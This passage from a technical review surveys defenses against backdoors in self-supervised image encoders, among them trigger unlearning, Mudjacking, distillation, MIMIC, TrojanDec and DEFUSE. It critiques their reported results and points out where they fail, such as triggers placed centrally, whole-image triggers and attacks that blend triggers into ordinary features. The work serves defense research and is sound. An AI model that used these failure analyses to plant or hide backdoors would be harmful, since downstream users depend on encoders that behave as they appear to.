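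Supplying the references by hand solves one problem with clusters, because a defender who suspects the digit-one attack can add a picture of that digit even if none of the other images contain digits. But guessing every possible target is much harder, and each candidate requires another search. For a general-purpose encoder, there could be thousands of candidate classes.

The choice of picture may matter too. A defender's picture could have an embedding far from the one the attacker chose, making it as poor a reference as two of Jia and colleagues' truck pictures.

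### Newer detectors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *SSLDefender*, use neither clusters nor reference images. In their method, a generator network turns random noise into a candidate trigger. They train the generator to make the embeddings of different triggered images similar, as DECREE does, and guide the search with an estimate of mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another). The defender doesn't have to guess the target, but the method doesn't test whether an encoder is backdoored. The defender assumes that it is and uses the recovered trigger to repair it.

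Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a more recent detector for self-supervised models in *DBSSL*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

Other recent work studies image-text models. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tests the text encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP by trying to recover the embedding that the attacker's trigger produces. The defender needs the model's weights, but not its training data or knowledge of its future tasks. Since the backdoor is in the text encoder, we can't infer from the results how well the method would work on images. CLIP-Inspector, which Jin and colleagues describe in their review of defenses, searches for image triggers using pictures unlike those of the user's task, but it is designed for CLIP models that a user has adapted by training the prompts. Those models come with a list of classes, which a plain image encoder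 lacks.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that encoder scans can be sensitive to the choice of layer and distance measure. This applies to SSL-Cleanse, which uses distances between embeddings both to form clusters and to recover triggers. The survey also notes that an attacker can design poisoned images whose embeddings have the same statistics as those of clean images, and recommends combining encoder scans with checks of the training data and the downstream model.

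## Removing a backdoor by unlearning, fine-tuning and distillation

A defender who finds a backdoor in an encoder can discard the encoder, but pretraining a replacement may be too expensive. Several methods try to repair the encoder instead, and they differ mainly in how much the defender must know about the attack. Some need the trigger, one needs a single image that the trigger caused a classifier to mislabel, and the rest need only clean images.

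### Unlearning a recovered trigger

SSL-Cleanse repairs an encoder by training it to ignore the triggers that the SSL-Cleanse detector recovered for suspicious clusters. This assumes the recovered triggers are close enough to the attacker's trigger that the encoder will ignore the real one too.

Let *f* be the suspect encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and *f*′ a copy that the program will repair. The program takes a clean image from one cluster and makes two random views of it, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Half the time, it also puts a trigger on the second view, choosing one that the detector recovered for a different cluster. The original encoder processes the first view, the copy processes the second, and training lowers the loss

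$$\ell=-\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x_1),\,f'(\tilde{x}_2)\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}_2$ is the second view with or without the trigger. If the picture shows a cat, the copy learns to give a triggered cat the embedding that the original encoder gives a clean cat. The backdoored original can provide the correct answer because it only receives the clean view. The views without a trigger keep the copy's embeddings of ordinary images from drifting. Zheng and colleagues report that adding the trigger half the time gave the best balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy.

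The table averages their results over BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2.

| Pretraining data and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 83.1% | 81.9% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 81.8% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 60.8% | 59.6% | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 52.3% | 50.9% | 41.9% | 0.3% |

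These results almost certainly leave out the encoders that the detector missed. With BYOL and SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, the detector missed 12 of 50 backdoored encoders, so there was no trigger to unlearn for those 12. If the average ASR after repair included them at their original ASR of about 33 percent, it would be around 8 percent, but Zheng and colleagues report 0.14 percent. The repair step therefore works very well when detection succeeds, but a defender can't rely on it otherwise.

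Unlearning can also fail when the search recovers the wrong trigger. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, trained encoders to ignore the triggers that DECREE recovered. On encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, the average ASR fell only from 97.7 to 78.1 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.7 percent, a larger loss than SSL-Cleanse caused. The repair worked better on SSL-Backdoor, where the ASR fell from 50.7 to 14.7 percent, although accuracy again dropped by seven points.

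This is surprising because DECREE detects BadEncoder almost perfectly. But a detector only needs to find some small pattern that makes the embeddings similar. If the encoder responds to many such patterns, learning to ignore one may leave it sensitive to the others, including the attacker's. Han and colleagues blame the quality of the recovered triggers and point out that DECREE searches only once, on a frozen encoder.

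Searching repeatedly as the encoder changes should help, and MOTH, a defense for labeled classifiers, does this. In the same experiment, an adapted version of MOTH lowered BadEncoder's ASR to 24.6 percent, but clean accuracy fell by 17 points to 59.2 percent. Unlearning a wrong pattern can itself do harm, as it may have in the GhostEncoder test.

*SSL-ABD* (2023) deals with encoders from a provider or third party who controlled the training. According to Zheng and colleagues, it simulates possible triggers by adversarial optimization, then removes the backdoor by distilling embeddings into a new encoder. They object that the trigger is hard to simulate if the defender doesn't know the target class. DECREE can search for a trigger without a target, so the objection isn't decisive, but DECREE's poor results in the unlearning test suggest that finding the trigger this way is hard. SSLDefender,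 by Zhang and colleagues, also combines unlearning with distillation, using triggers from its generator network.

### Starting from one misclassified picture

Sometimes a defender learns about a backdoor because somebody uses it. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) considers a company that offers an encoder as a cloud service. A customer's classifier mislabels a picture of a truck with a white square in the corner. The customer sends the company this picture, $x_b$, and a reference picture of a truck that the classifier labeled correctly, $x_r$. The company never has access to the classifier.

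Mudjacking first locates the trigger in the misclassified picture $x_b$, assuming that the trigger is the main reason the two truck pictures have different embeddings. It hides one region of $x_b$ at a time and measures how the dissimilarity, $1-\mathrm{sim}(f(x_b),f(x_r))$, changes. If hiding a region makes the two embeddings much more alike, the pixels there get a high score. It then uses k-means to split the pixels into two groups by score and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger *t*.

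It then trains a copy *f*′ of the encoder to increase three similarities:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f'(x_b),f'(x_r)),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(f(x),f'(x)),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(f'(x\oplus t),f'(x))$$

Here *x* ranges over a set of clean, unlabeled images and the reference picture. The first similarity corrects the reported mistake, and the second preserves the embeddings of ordinary images. The third teaches the encoder to ignore the trigger on any picture, much like SSL-Cleanse's repair. When Liu and colleagues left out the third, the ASR after repair was 26.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent. Leaving out the second lowered clean accuracy from 76.6 to 48.5 percent.

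They compared several repairs on a CIFAR-10 encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, using STL-10 as the downstream task.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Encoder: match the two reported pictures only | 69.6% | 32.5% | 40.6% |
| Encoder: fine-pruning | 71.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| Encoder: Mudjacking | 76.6% | 73.4% | 2.4% |
| Classifier only: retrain with the reported picture | 76.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
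| Classifier only: retrain with the exact trigger | 76.3% | 58.9% | 3.5% |

The last two rows show why a customer can't fully solve the problem alone. Retraining the classifier with the reported picture gave the lowest ASR in the table, but the classifier still got 89 percent of triggered images wrong because it had learned to assign them to another wrong class. As long as the encoder gives triggered ships and triggered trucks similar embeddings, a classifier has little information to tell them apart. A low ASR therefore doesn't prove that a repair worked, and accuracy on triggered images is a better test.

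Mudjacking also worked against data poisoning, lowering CorruptEncoder's ASR from 94.3 to 1.6 percent on one ImageNet task and from 71.9 to 2.2 percent on pet breeds. In these experiments, however, Liu and colleagues used 50,000 clean images, which for CIFAR-10 is the entire training set. The results on STL-10 leveled off at 5,000 images, so about that many may be enough. The images don't have to come from the pretraining set, since using STL-10 or ImageNet images instead of CIFAR-10 changed the ASR by less than half a percentage point.

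The repair again depends on recovering the right trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor with a faint pattern over the whole image. The hiding procedure couldn't isolate this pattern, and Mudjacking lowered the ASR only from 83.1 to 59.8 percent. When they supplied the exact pattern, the ASR fell to 7.4 percent and accuracy on triggered images rose to 71.7 percent, so Mudjacking's weak point here was finding the trigger.

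An attacker can also vary the position of the patch. Mudjacking normally trains the encoder with the trigger in the place where it was found, which left an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.4 percent against a patch at random positions. Training with random positions too reduced the ASR to 3.5 percent. If the attacker uses two different patches, the company has to wait for a report of each. The ASR was 38.4 percent after the first report and 2.3 percent after the second.

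Because the repair relies on customer reports, it cannot begin until at least one attack has succeeded. The customer must also recognize the mistake and report it honestly. Liu and colleagues do not establish what a malicious customer could do to the encoder with a fabricated report.

### Fine-tuning and pruning without a trigger

A user who knows nothing about the trigger can fine-tune the whole encoder on a downstream task instead of keeping it frozen, in the hope that training on clean labeled images will overwrite the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues found that this reduced false positives from 1,709 to 686 out of 4,950, which still left an ASR of about 14 percent. Fine-tuning also adapts the encoder to one task, which makes it less useful as a general encoder, and every other user would have to repeat the repair.

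Fine-tuning on clean unlabeled images avoids the second problem. In the MIMIC experiments, where each defense had 2,000 clean images, fine-tuning lowered BadEncoder's average ASR from 97.7 to 17.5 percent, but clean accuracy fell by eight points, to 68.2 percent. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to the encoder overfitting the small dataset and forgetting what it had learned before.

Pruning instead deletes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. With the same 2,000 images, it left an ASR of 21.0 percent, no better than fine-tuning alone, so the deletions don't seem to have helped much. It did better in the Mudjacking comparison, after 50 passes of fine-tuning on the pretraining data.

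Adversarial neuron pruning instead assumes that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. It searches for changes that raise the loss and deletes the neurons that react most. Encoders have no classification loss, so Han and colleagues used the contrastive loss. After pruning, the attack success rate averaged 32.5 percent, and it was 75.9 percent on STL-10 for a CIFAR-10 encoder. Pruning depends on the backdoor having its own neurons. Li and colleagues found little such separation in poisoned contrastive encoders, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that it is also hard to exploit in an encoder that the attacker edited.

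### Distillation and its premise

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To remove a backdoor, the defender uses the suspect encoder as the teacher and trains the student only on clean images. The premise is that clean images don't activate the backdoor, so the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on ordinary images but not its response to the trigger.

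Saha and colleagues proposed distillation as a defense for encoders when they introduced SSL-Backdoor. They compare the trigger to a class missing from the student's training images. If a teacher knows 100 kinds of object but its student sees pictures of only 99, the student shouldn't learn much about the missing one.

An encoder has no class probabilities for the student to copy, so Saha and colleagues use a method called CompRess. It picks a set of random "anchor" images and computes how similar an input's embedding is to each anchor's. It then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If the teacher gives the anchors probabilities $p_k$ and the student gives them $q_k$, training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

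$$D=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose the teacher assigns three anchors probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.085, and it reaches zero when the two lists match. Reducing it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's similarities between pictures.

The defense neutralized the attack but needed a lot of trusted data. With clean images equal to 25 percent of ImageNet-100 (about 32,000 images), the student reached 44.6 percent accuracy, compared with 49.9 percent for a clean encoder. With 5 percent, its accuracy was only 32.1 percent. Tejankar and colleagues cite this dependence on trusted data as a reason to filter the training set with PatchSearch instead, and warn that trusted images can introduce their own biases. But someone who has only the finished encoder can't filter its training set.

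A student can learn a backdoor from its teacher even when none of its training images contain the trigger. In the MIMIC experiments, Han and colleagues trained a student from random weights on clean images. They used the contrastive loss and a loss that matched the student's final embeddings to those of a backdoored teacher. The student still had an ASR of 69 percent. Ordinary images contain bright corners and hard edges, and a student that imitates the teacher's response to these might also pick up much of its response to a white square. If so, the comparison with a missing class is too optimistic, because parts of the trigger do appear in the training images.

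### The student's starting weights

A simplified encoder shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose its output is $w_1u+w_2v$, where *u* measures the object in the picture and *v* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If training minimizes the squared difference *e* between the student's output and the teacher's, the gradient for the second weight is

$$\frac{\partial e^2}{\partial w_2}=2e\,v$$

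On clean images *v* is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and $w_2$ never changes. A student that starts with the backdoored value $w_2=5$ keeps it however many clean images it trains on, and one that starts near 0 stays near 0. Real encoders use the same weights for many purposes, so training can weaken an old backdoor or pass on a new one, but the starting weights still matter.

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of student: a copy of the backdoored encoder, an encoder with random weights, and an encoder with random weights that was given a "warm-up", a short contrastive pretraining on clean images. The teacher was the backdoored encoder after an attempt to clean it by fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning or MOTH. All the experiments used 5 percent of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images.

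Without a defense, the encoders had an average accuracy of 74.4 percent and an average attack success rate of 80.6 percent, calculated from the results for BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor.

| Student's starting weights | Accuracy lost, all teachers | ASR, all teachers | Accuracy lost, fine-tuned teacher | ASR, fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 6.2 points | 19.5% | 4.3 points | 18.4% |
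| Random | 11.0 points | 12.8% | 4.5 points | 11.7% |
| Random with warm-up | 5.8 points | 13.2% | 4.9 points | 12.1% |

As expected, students that started from the backdoored weights kept more of the backdoor. With a fine-tuned teacher, they did no better than the teacher, which had an average attack success rate of 17.8 percent.

Randomly initialized students lost the most accuracy on average, but nearly all of the extra loss occurred with the poorer teachers. With MOTH as the teacher, for example, a random student's accuracy on traffic signs fell to 19.5 percent for an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder. A random student starts with no useful features, so it depends heavily on its teacher, and the warm-up gives it some features of its own. With a fine-tuned teacher, the warm-up made little difference.

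Small differences in the results for different students and teachers don't mean much, because several pairs of accuracy and ASR values are identical to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. The advantage of starting from random weights rather than backdoored ones is larger and appears for both attacks when the teacher is fine-tuned.

### Interpreting the headline result

In the summary of their study, as revised in January 2026, Han and colleagues report that distillation lowered the ASR from 80.87 to 27.51 percent, with a 6.35 percent drop in accuracy. The two ASRs don't seem to describe the same encoders. The higher one matches their average over both attacks, BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, while the lower one matches the result for BadEncoder alone when the student started from the backdoored weights. That setup lowered the ASR from 99.2 to 27.5 percent for BadEncoder and from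 62.0 to 9.3 percent for SSL-Backdoor.

Their best setup, with a fine-tuned teacher and a warmed-up student, lowered the average ASR from 80.6 to 12.1 percent and reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. The remaining ASR may overstate what is left of the backdoor because, like Jia and colleagues, they include images of the target class when calculating it. A perfectly clean encoder would therefore score about 10 percent on STL-10, compared with 12.2 percent for the repaired BadEncoder encoder. SVHN had the highest remaining ASR, at 28.5 percent. Han and colleagues attribute this to the distracting extra digits in its images, but a clean encoder might also have a high ASR on SVHN, as Jia and colleagues' did.

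The choice of loss also affected the result. The best one compares "attention maps", which record where in the picture a layer is most active. If $a_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*), the map is

$$A(i,j)=\sum_c |a_c(i,j)|^p$$

With *p* = 2, a position where two channels have activations of 3 and 1 gets a value of 10, and a position where both have 1 gets 2. The program scales each map to the same length before comparing teacher and student, so the student learns where to concentrate its activations but not how strong they should be overall. A loss that matches intermediate features directly did nearly as well, leaving an ASR of 13.9 percent.

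AFD, another attention loss, had a slightly lower average ASR of 11.2 percent, but accuracy fell by 25 points. In one case on traffic signs, the ASR was 0.2 percent and accuracy was 12.9 percent. An encoder that can no longer recognize most images will also rarely send triggered images to the target class.

Distillation was less reliable against strong or carefully designed triggers. With a white square 15 pixels wide, which covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, the ASR on STL-10 was still 36.3 percent after repair. CTRL's ASR fell from 44.1 to 9.7 percent, but BLTO's fell only from 52.5 to 41.0 percent. In BLTO, the attacker optimizes the trigger for contrastive training. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones, in which case a student can't learn the ordinary features without also learning part of the backdoor.

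### MIMIC

MIMIC, developed by mostly the same team, trains a student from random weights, using the backdoored encoder as the teacher without cleaning it first. Its premise is that the teacher's useful knowledge lies mostly in its later layers, so the student should copy those most closely.

To find out how closely to copy each layer, MIMIC passes clean images through the teacher and estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final embedding. It can't calculate this exactly, so it trains a small network to estimate a lower bound. If $m_l$ is the estimate for layer *l*, the layer's weight is

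$$\beta_l=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\frac{m_l-\bar m}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar m$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. Suppose three layers have estimates of 1, 2 and 3, with $\alpha_0=1$ and $\alpha_1=0.5$. Their weights are then about 0.39, 1 and 1.61.

The student then trains on three goals at once:

1. A clone loss makes its embeddings similar to the teacher's.
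2. The ordinary contrastive loss helps it learn from the clean images directly.
3. An attention loss matches the two networks' attention maps layer by layer, using the weights $\beta_l$.

Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final embedding can't decrease from one layer to the next. But this holds for any network in which each layer receives its input from the one before, so it doesn't help distinguish useful knowledge from a backdoor. They also measured very little mutual information on triggered images, which would be expected if the embeddings of those images are nearly identical, because a layer then has hardly any variation to predict. In practice, the weights mainly make the student match later layers more closely.

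MIMIC's empirical results are stronger than its theoretical justification. With 2,000 clean images (4 percent of CIFAR-10), it lowered the average ASR from 97.7 to 8.1 percent for BadEncoder and from 50.7 to 9.8 percent for SSL-Backdoor. These averages cover encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, each with three downstream tasks. On BadEncoder, the next best of the seven other defenses left an ASR of 14.0 percent, with accuracy 11 points lower. MIMIC also worked when a quarter of the defender's supposedly clean images contained the trigger, which is useful because defenders can rarely be certain that a dataset is clean.

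Average accuracy was slightly higher after MIMIC than before (76.8 percent against 76.3 percent for BadEncoder), but only because accuracy on SVHN rose by about seven points. It fell by two to four points on the other tasks. Han and colleagues also tested what happens when a defender applies MIMIC to encoders that had no backdoor. The three accuracies they report match those for the repaired backdoored encoders to two decimal places. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such an exact match, so the test doesn't provide much evidence.

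It is also unclear why MIMIC removes the backdoor. The clone and contrastive losses alone left an ASR of 69 percent. Adding the layer weights and attention loss lowers it, even though they make the student copy more of the same backdoored teacher. Han and colleagues argue that the attention loss aligns the student with neurons that respond to ordinary content. Matching attention across the whole image may make it harder for the student to rely on one corner, but their experiments don't test this directly.

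All of this evidence comes from small images and mostly ten-class datasets. On ImageNet-100, the student in Saha and colleagues' defense lost almost 18 points of accuracy with 5 percent of the data. MIMIC might do better on that dataset, but its CIFAR-10 results don't show that 4 percent of the data would be enough.

### Repairing or pretraining again

SSL-Cleanse requires the least computation of these repairs. On ImageNet-100, Zheng and colleagues recovered the triggers in about 20 minutes and unlearned them in 7 minutes, using two consumer graphics cards. Pretraining on the same dataset takes hours. Distillation also saves a lot of computation, because each pass covers only 4 or 5 percent of the images.

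Mudjacking's default settings save much less compute on a small encoder. The repair makes 200 passes over 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Han and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 encoders with 300 passes over the same number of images. Anyone with 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images could pretrain a new encoder instead and avoid the risk that the repair missed something. A repair with 50 passes would take less compute and still leave an ASR of only 3.5 percent. Customers may have to retrain their classifiers after any repair, because the embeddings change.

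OpenAI trained CLIP, a large encoder, on about 400 million image-text pairs, which few defenders could collect, let alone check for poison. Liu and colleagues repaired a backdoored CLIP encoder with 50,000 ImageNet images, 0.0125 percent as many. The attack success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9 to 0.4 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 96.7 to 95.7 percent.

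## Checking inputs at test time against what the image shows

A customer of a cloud service that returns only embeddings can't repair the encoder, but can still check each image before relying on its embedding. The methods in this section rest on the premise that a triggered image's embedding no longer matches what the image shows. A triggered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but its embedding might be that of a banana. Any working backdoor has to cause such a mismatch, so in principle a defender can detect it without knowing anything about the trigger. The hard part is working out what the image shows without trusting the suspect encoder.

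### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) train a decoder, a network that turns an encoder's embedding back into a picture. The decoder learns from ordinary images that banana embeddings go with pictures of bananas. If it then receives the embedding of a dog image containing the trigger, it should produce a picture unlike the dog.

An embedding doesn't contain enough detail to restore every pixel, so DeDe also gives the decoder a few small patches of the original image. It hides 90 percent of the image during training and 99 percent during testing, which makes the decoder rely more on the embedding during testing. With patches 4 pixels wide, a CIFAR-10 image has 64 patches. About six are visible in training and at most one in testing, so the visible patches rarely include much of the trigger.

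The score for an image *x* is its reconstruction error:

$$\ell(x)=\left\|x-h\left(f(x),\,M\odot x\right)\right\|^2$$

Here *f* is the suspect encoder, *h* is the decoder, and $M\odot x$ is the image with most of its patches hidden. DeDe flags the image if the error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. The training images don't need labels, and they can come from a different source than the pretraining data or include up to 1 percent poisoned images.

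Hou and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeDe's AUC was 0.98 for BadEncoder, 0.91 for CTRL and 1.00 for the false-caption attack on CLIP. It was also 1.00 for DRUPE, an attack that trains the encoder to blend triggered embeddings in with ordinary ones. ASSET, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 0.86 on DRUPE and 0.56 on the false captions.

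The CTRL result required special settings. CTRL's triggered embeddings lay far from those of ordinary images, so Hou and colleagues added embeddings of random noise to the training data and hid only 75 percent of each image. A defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know to make these changes.

False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. In a test with 100 triggered images among 10,000, DeDe found 92 of the BadEncoder images but wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the clean images, or about 820.

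### Hiding one region at a time

In *TrojanDec*, Liu, Wang and Jia (2025) use a narrower form of the premise that applies only to patch triggers. They assume that the embedding of a triggered picture depends on one small region. A clean picture should keep roughly the same embedding when a square covers part of it. A triggered picture should keep the target's embedding unless the square covers the trigger.

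For a 32 × 32 pixel image, TrojanDec places a 15-pixel-wide square at every possible position, producing 18 × 18 = 324 masked copies. It fills each square with new random pixels, because an attacker who knew a fixed filling could use the same pattern as the trigger. It then computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and the original image's embedding. In one triggered image, copies that hid at least a quarter of the trigger mostly had similarities below 0.7, while most of the others were above 0.9.

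The program must then decide whether the 324 similarities form one group or two. K-means will split any set of numbers in two if told to, so TrojanDec uses the gap statistic, which measures whether a split fits the data better than it would fit evenly spread numbers. Let $W_1$ be the sum of squared distances from the mean when all the similarities form one group, and $W_2$ the sum after k-means has split them into two. Let $W_1^*$ and $W_2^*$ be the same sums for evenly spread random numbers. TrojanDec flags the image if

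$$\log\frac{W_1}{W_2}-\mathrm{mean}\left(\log\frac{W_1^*}{W_2^*}\right)>s$$

where *s* is a small allowance for random variation.

Splitting evenly spread numbers down the middle cuts the sum to a quarter, so the ratio must exceed about 4 for TrojanDec to flag an image. Suppose 200 similarities lie around 0.95 and 124 around 0.50, each group with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $W_1$ is about 16.3 and $W_2$ about 0.81, so the ratio is about 20 and TrojanDec flags the image. If the similarities form a single bell-shaped group, the ratio is only about 2.8 and the image passes.

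Against BadEncoder on small images, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1 percent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged at most 1.0 percent of clean ones. On backdoored versions of Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP, it missed at most 1.2 percent and wrongly flagged at most 3.2 percent. The longer technical version of *TrojanDec* (2025) also covers data poisoning. TrojanDec missed none of the triggered inputs for SSL-Backdoor and 1.3 percent for CorruptEncoder, and wrongly flagged 2.3 and 3.8 percent of clean inputs, respectively.

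TrojanDec doesn't need any clean images. STRIP and Beatrix, two older input checks, do need them, and STRIP was still less accurate with 30.

If the squares are so large that every one covers part of the trigger, all the copies lose the target's embedding, and the similarities form one low group instead of two. On 32-pixel images, Liu and colleagues found that detection was reliable for squares less than 17 pixels wide. Squares at least 17 pixels wide always cover the middle of the image.

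For 224-pixel images, the squares were 150 pixels wide and moved in steps of 10 pixels. All 64 squares cover the same central region, 80 pixels wide. A 50-pixel trigger placed there would be hidden in every copy, and the image would probably pass the check. The test with triggers at random positions used small images and 15-pixel squares, so it doesn't rule this out. Smaller squares should solve the problem but would require more copies.

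Liu and colleagues leave triggers other than patches to future work. Covering one square of an image leaves most of a whole-image trigger like CTRL's visible, so the embedding may never change sharply. *BackdoorIDS* instead hides progressively more of the image and checks whether the resulting embeddings form one cluster, as they do for clean images, or several.

### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

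DeDe compares pixels, but two photographs of dogs can differ in almost every pixel, and an embedding holds little information about where the dog is in the picture. In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues instead redraw the picture with a diffusion model and check only whether the original and the new picture show the same thing.

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the program mixes a real picture $x_0$ with random noise ε:

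$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* increases. At $a_t=0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from this mixture. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description, usually a text prompt, that influences the picture it generates.

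DEFUSE adapts SDXL, a public text-to-image model, to take the suspect encoder's embedding in place of a text prompt. An added layer converts the embedding into four vectors of the kind SDXL normally gets from text. Training adjusts this layer and most of the parts of SDXL that process prompts. The rest stays fixed because SDXL can already generate realistic images.

To check a picture *x*, the defender gets its embedding from the suspect encoder and has the diffusion model draw a new picture $\hat x$ from it. A trusted reference encoder φ, by default DINOv2, then compares the two:

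$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\left(\phi(x),\,\phi(\hat x)\right)$$

A low score means the pictures show different things, so DEFUSE flags the input. For the CTRL attack, this score had an AUC of 0.90, while pixel distance on the same redrawn pictures had an AUC of 0.61.

The table compares DEFUSE with DeDe. Hou and colleagues report the AUC, while Chen and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. Half the test images carried triggers, so 0.5 is about chance level on both measures.

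| Attack | DeDe, original test | DeDe, retest by Chen and colleagues | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | not tested | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | not tested | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| False captions (CLIP) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to image size. They tested it on 224 × 224 pixel images and say that its original tests used 64 × 64. Larger images are harder to reconstruct, which makes pixel distances less informative. However, Hou and colleagues report using 32 × 32 images for the contrastive encoders and 224 × 224 for CLIP, so size alone doesn't explain the drop from 1.00 to 0.59 for the false-caption attack. Some of the 224-pixel images they show are enlarged small ones with little fine detail. If they also calculated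 the scores on such images, the original test was easier than its resolution suggests.

Another experiment in *DEFUSE* shows a weakness in DeDe that doesn't depend on size. On 32-pixel traffic signs, DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82 when the trigger was only 4 pixels wide, although the attack still succeeded 96 percent of the time. The decoder could copy so much from the visible patches that it largely ignored the embedding, and its reconstructions looked like the originals even when the embedding was wrong.

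DEFUSE also gives many false alarms. It found 85.2 percent of the SSL-Backdoor images, and 81.0 percent of the images it flagged carried the trigger. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, that means it flagged about 20 percent of the clean ones. If only 1 percent of a customer's inputs carried the trigger, about 4 percent of the alarms would be correct. For the false-caption attack, on which DEFUSE did best, 11 percent would be correct.

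The low precision also limits DEFUSE as a filter for training data. In the filtering test where PatchSearch did poorly, DEFUSE found 43.8 percent of the SSL-Backdoor images, and the ASR after retraining fell only from 51.2 to 49.1 percent. Adding a classifier trained with clean images helped greatly, as it did with PatchSearch. It raised the share found to 99.8 percent and lowered the ASR to 0.1 percent.

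DEFUSE tends to give low scores to clean images of crowded scenes, text and objects of unclear type, because the diffusion model can't reproduce their content well. The best cutoff also varies between datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from how well the model usually reproduces a dataset's images, but this relationship explains only about two thirds of the variation.

The diffusion model can check kinds of images it wasn't trained on. After training on ImageNet, it achieved an AUC of 0.90 on chest X-rays, 0.98 on pictures of skin lesions, and 0.95 and 0.96 on two sets of aerial photographs. Adding up to 30,000 poisoned images to its training data, about 3.3 percent of the total, made little difference.

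### Learning how independent encoders agree

*DEFUSE* generates an image only to give to a second encoder. *The Platonic Defense* skips the image and compares the embeddings directly. Neither paper compares its method with the other's. All five authors of *The Platonic Defense* also worked on *DEFUSE*, so the two papers don't provide independent support for relying on reference encoders.

The method is based on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. For example, if one encoder places dogs near wolves and far from ships, another probably does too, even though the two encoders use different coordinates. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement of this kind among eight models with different designs and training methods. The same networks with random weights showed almost none, so the agreement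 must come from training.

The defender passes each picture through the suspect encoder and *K* trusted ones. In the main experiments *K* is 2, with DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. A transformer network then converts all the embeddings into vectors of equal length. Let $h_s$ be the vector for the suspect encoder and $h_1,\dots,h_K$ those for the references. The "platonic energy" *E* measures how badly they fit together:

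$$-E=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

The program learns two numbers, α and β, where α is positive. Low energy means the encoders agree, and high energy means the input is suspicious.

The transformer trains on clean images only. For a matched example, all the embeddings come from the same picture. For a mismatched one, the program combines embeddings of different pictures, such as the suspect encoder's embedding of a ship with the references' embeddings of a dog. With *M* mismatched examples for each matched one, the loss is

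$$-\log\sigma(-E)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\left(1-\sigma(-E_m)\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *E* is the energy of the matched example, and $E_m$ is the energy of mismatched example *m*. The function σ turns a score into a probability that the embeddings belong together.

Suppose α is 10 and β is −5. A matched example with an average cosine of 0.9 has −*E* = 4 and a probability of 98 percent. A mismatched example with an average cosine of 0.1 has −*E* = −4 and a probability of 2 percent. A triggered image of a dog should resemble the mismatched example, because the references still represent a dog while the suspect encoder outputs the target's embedding.

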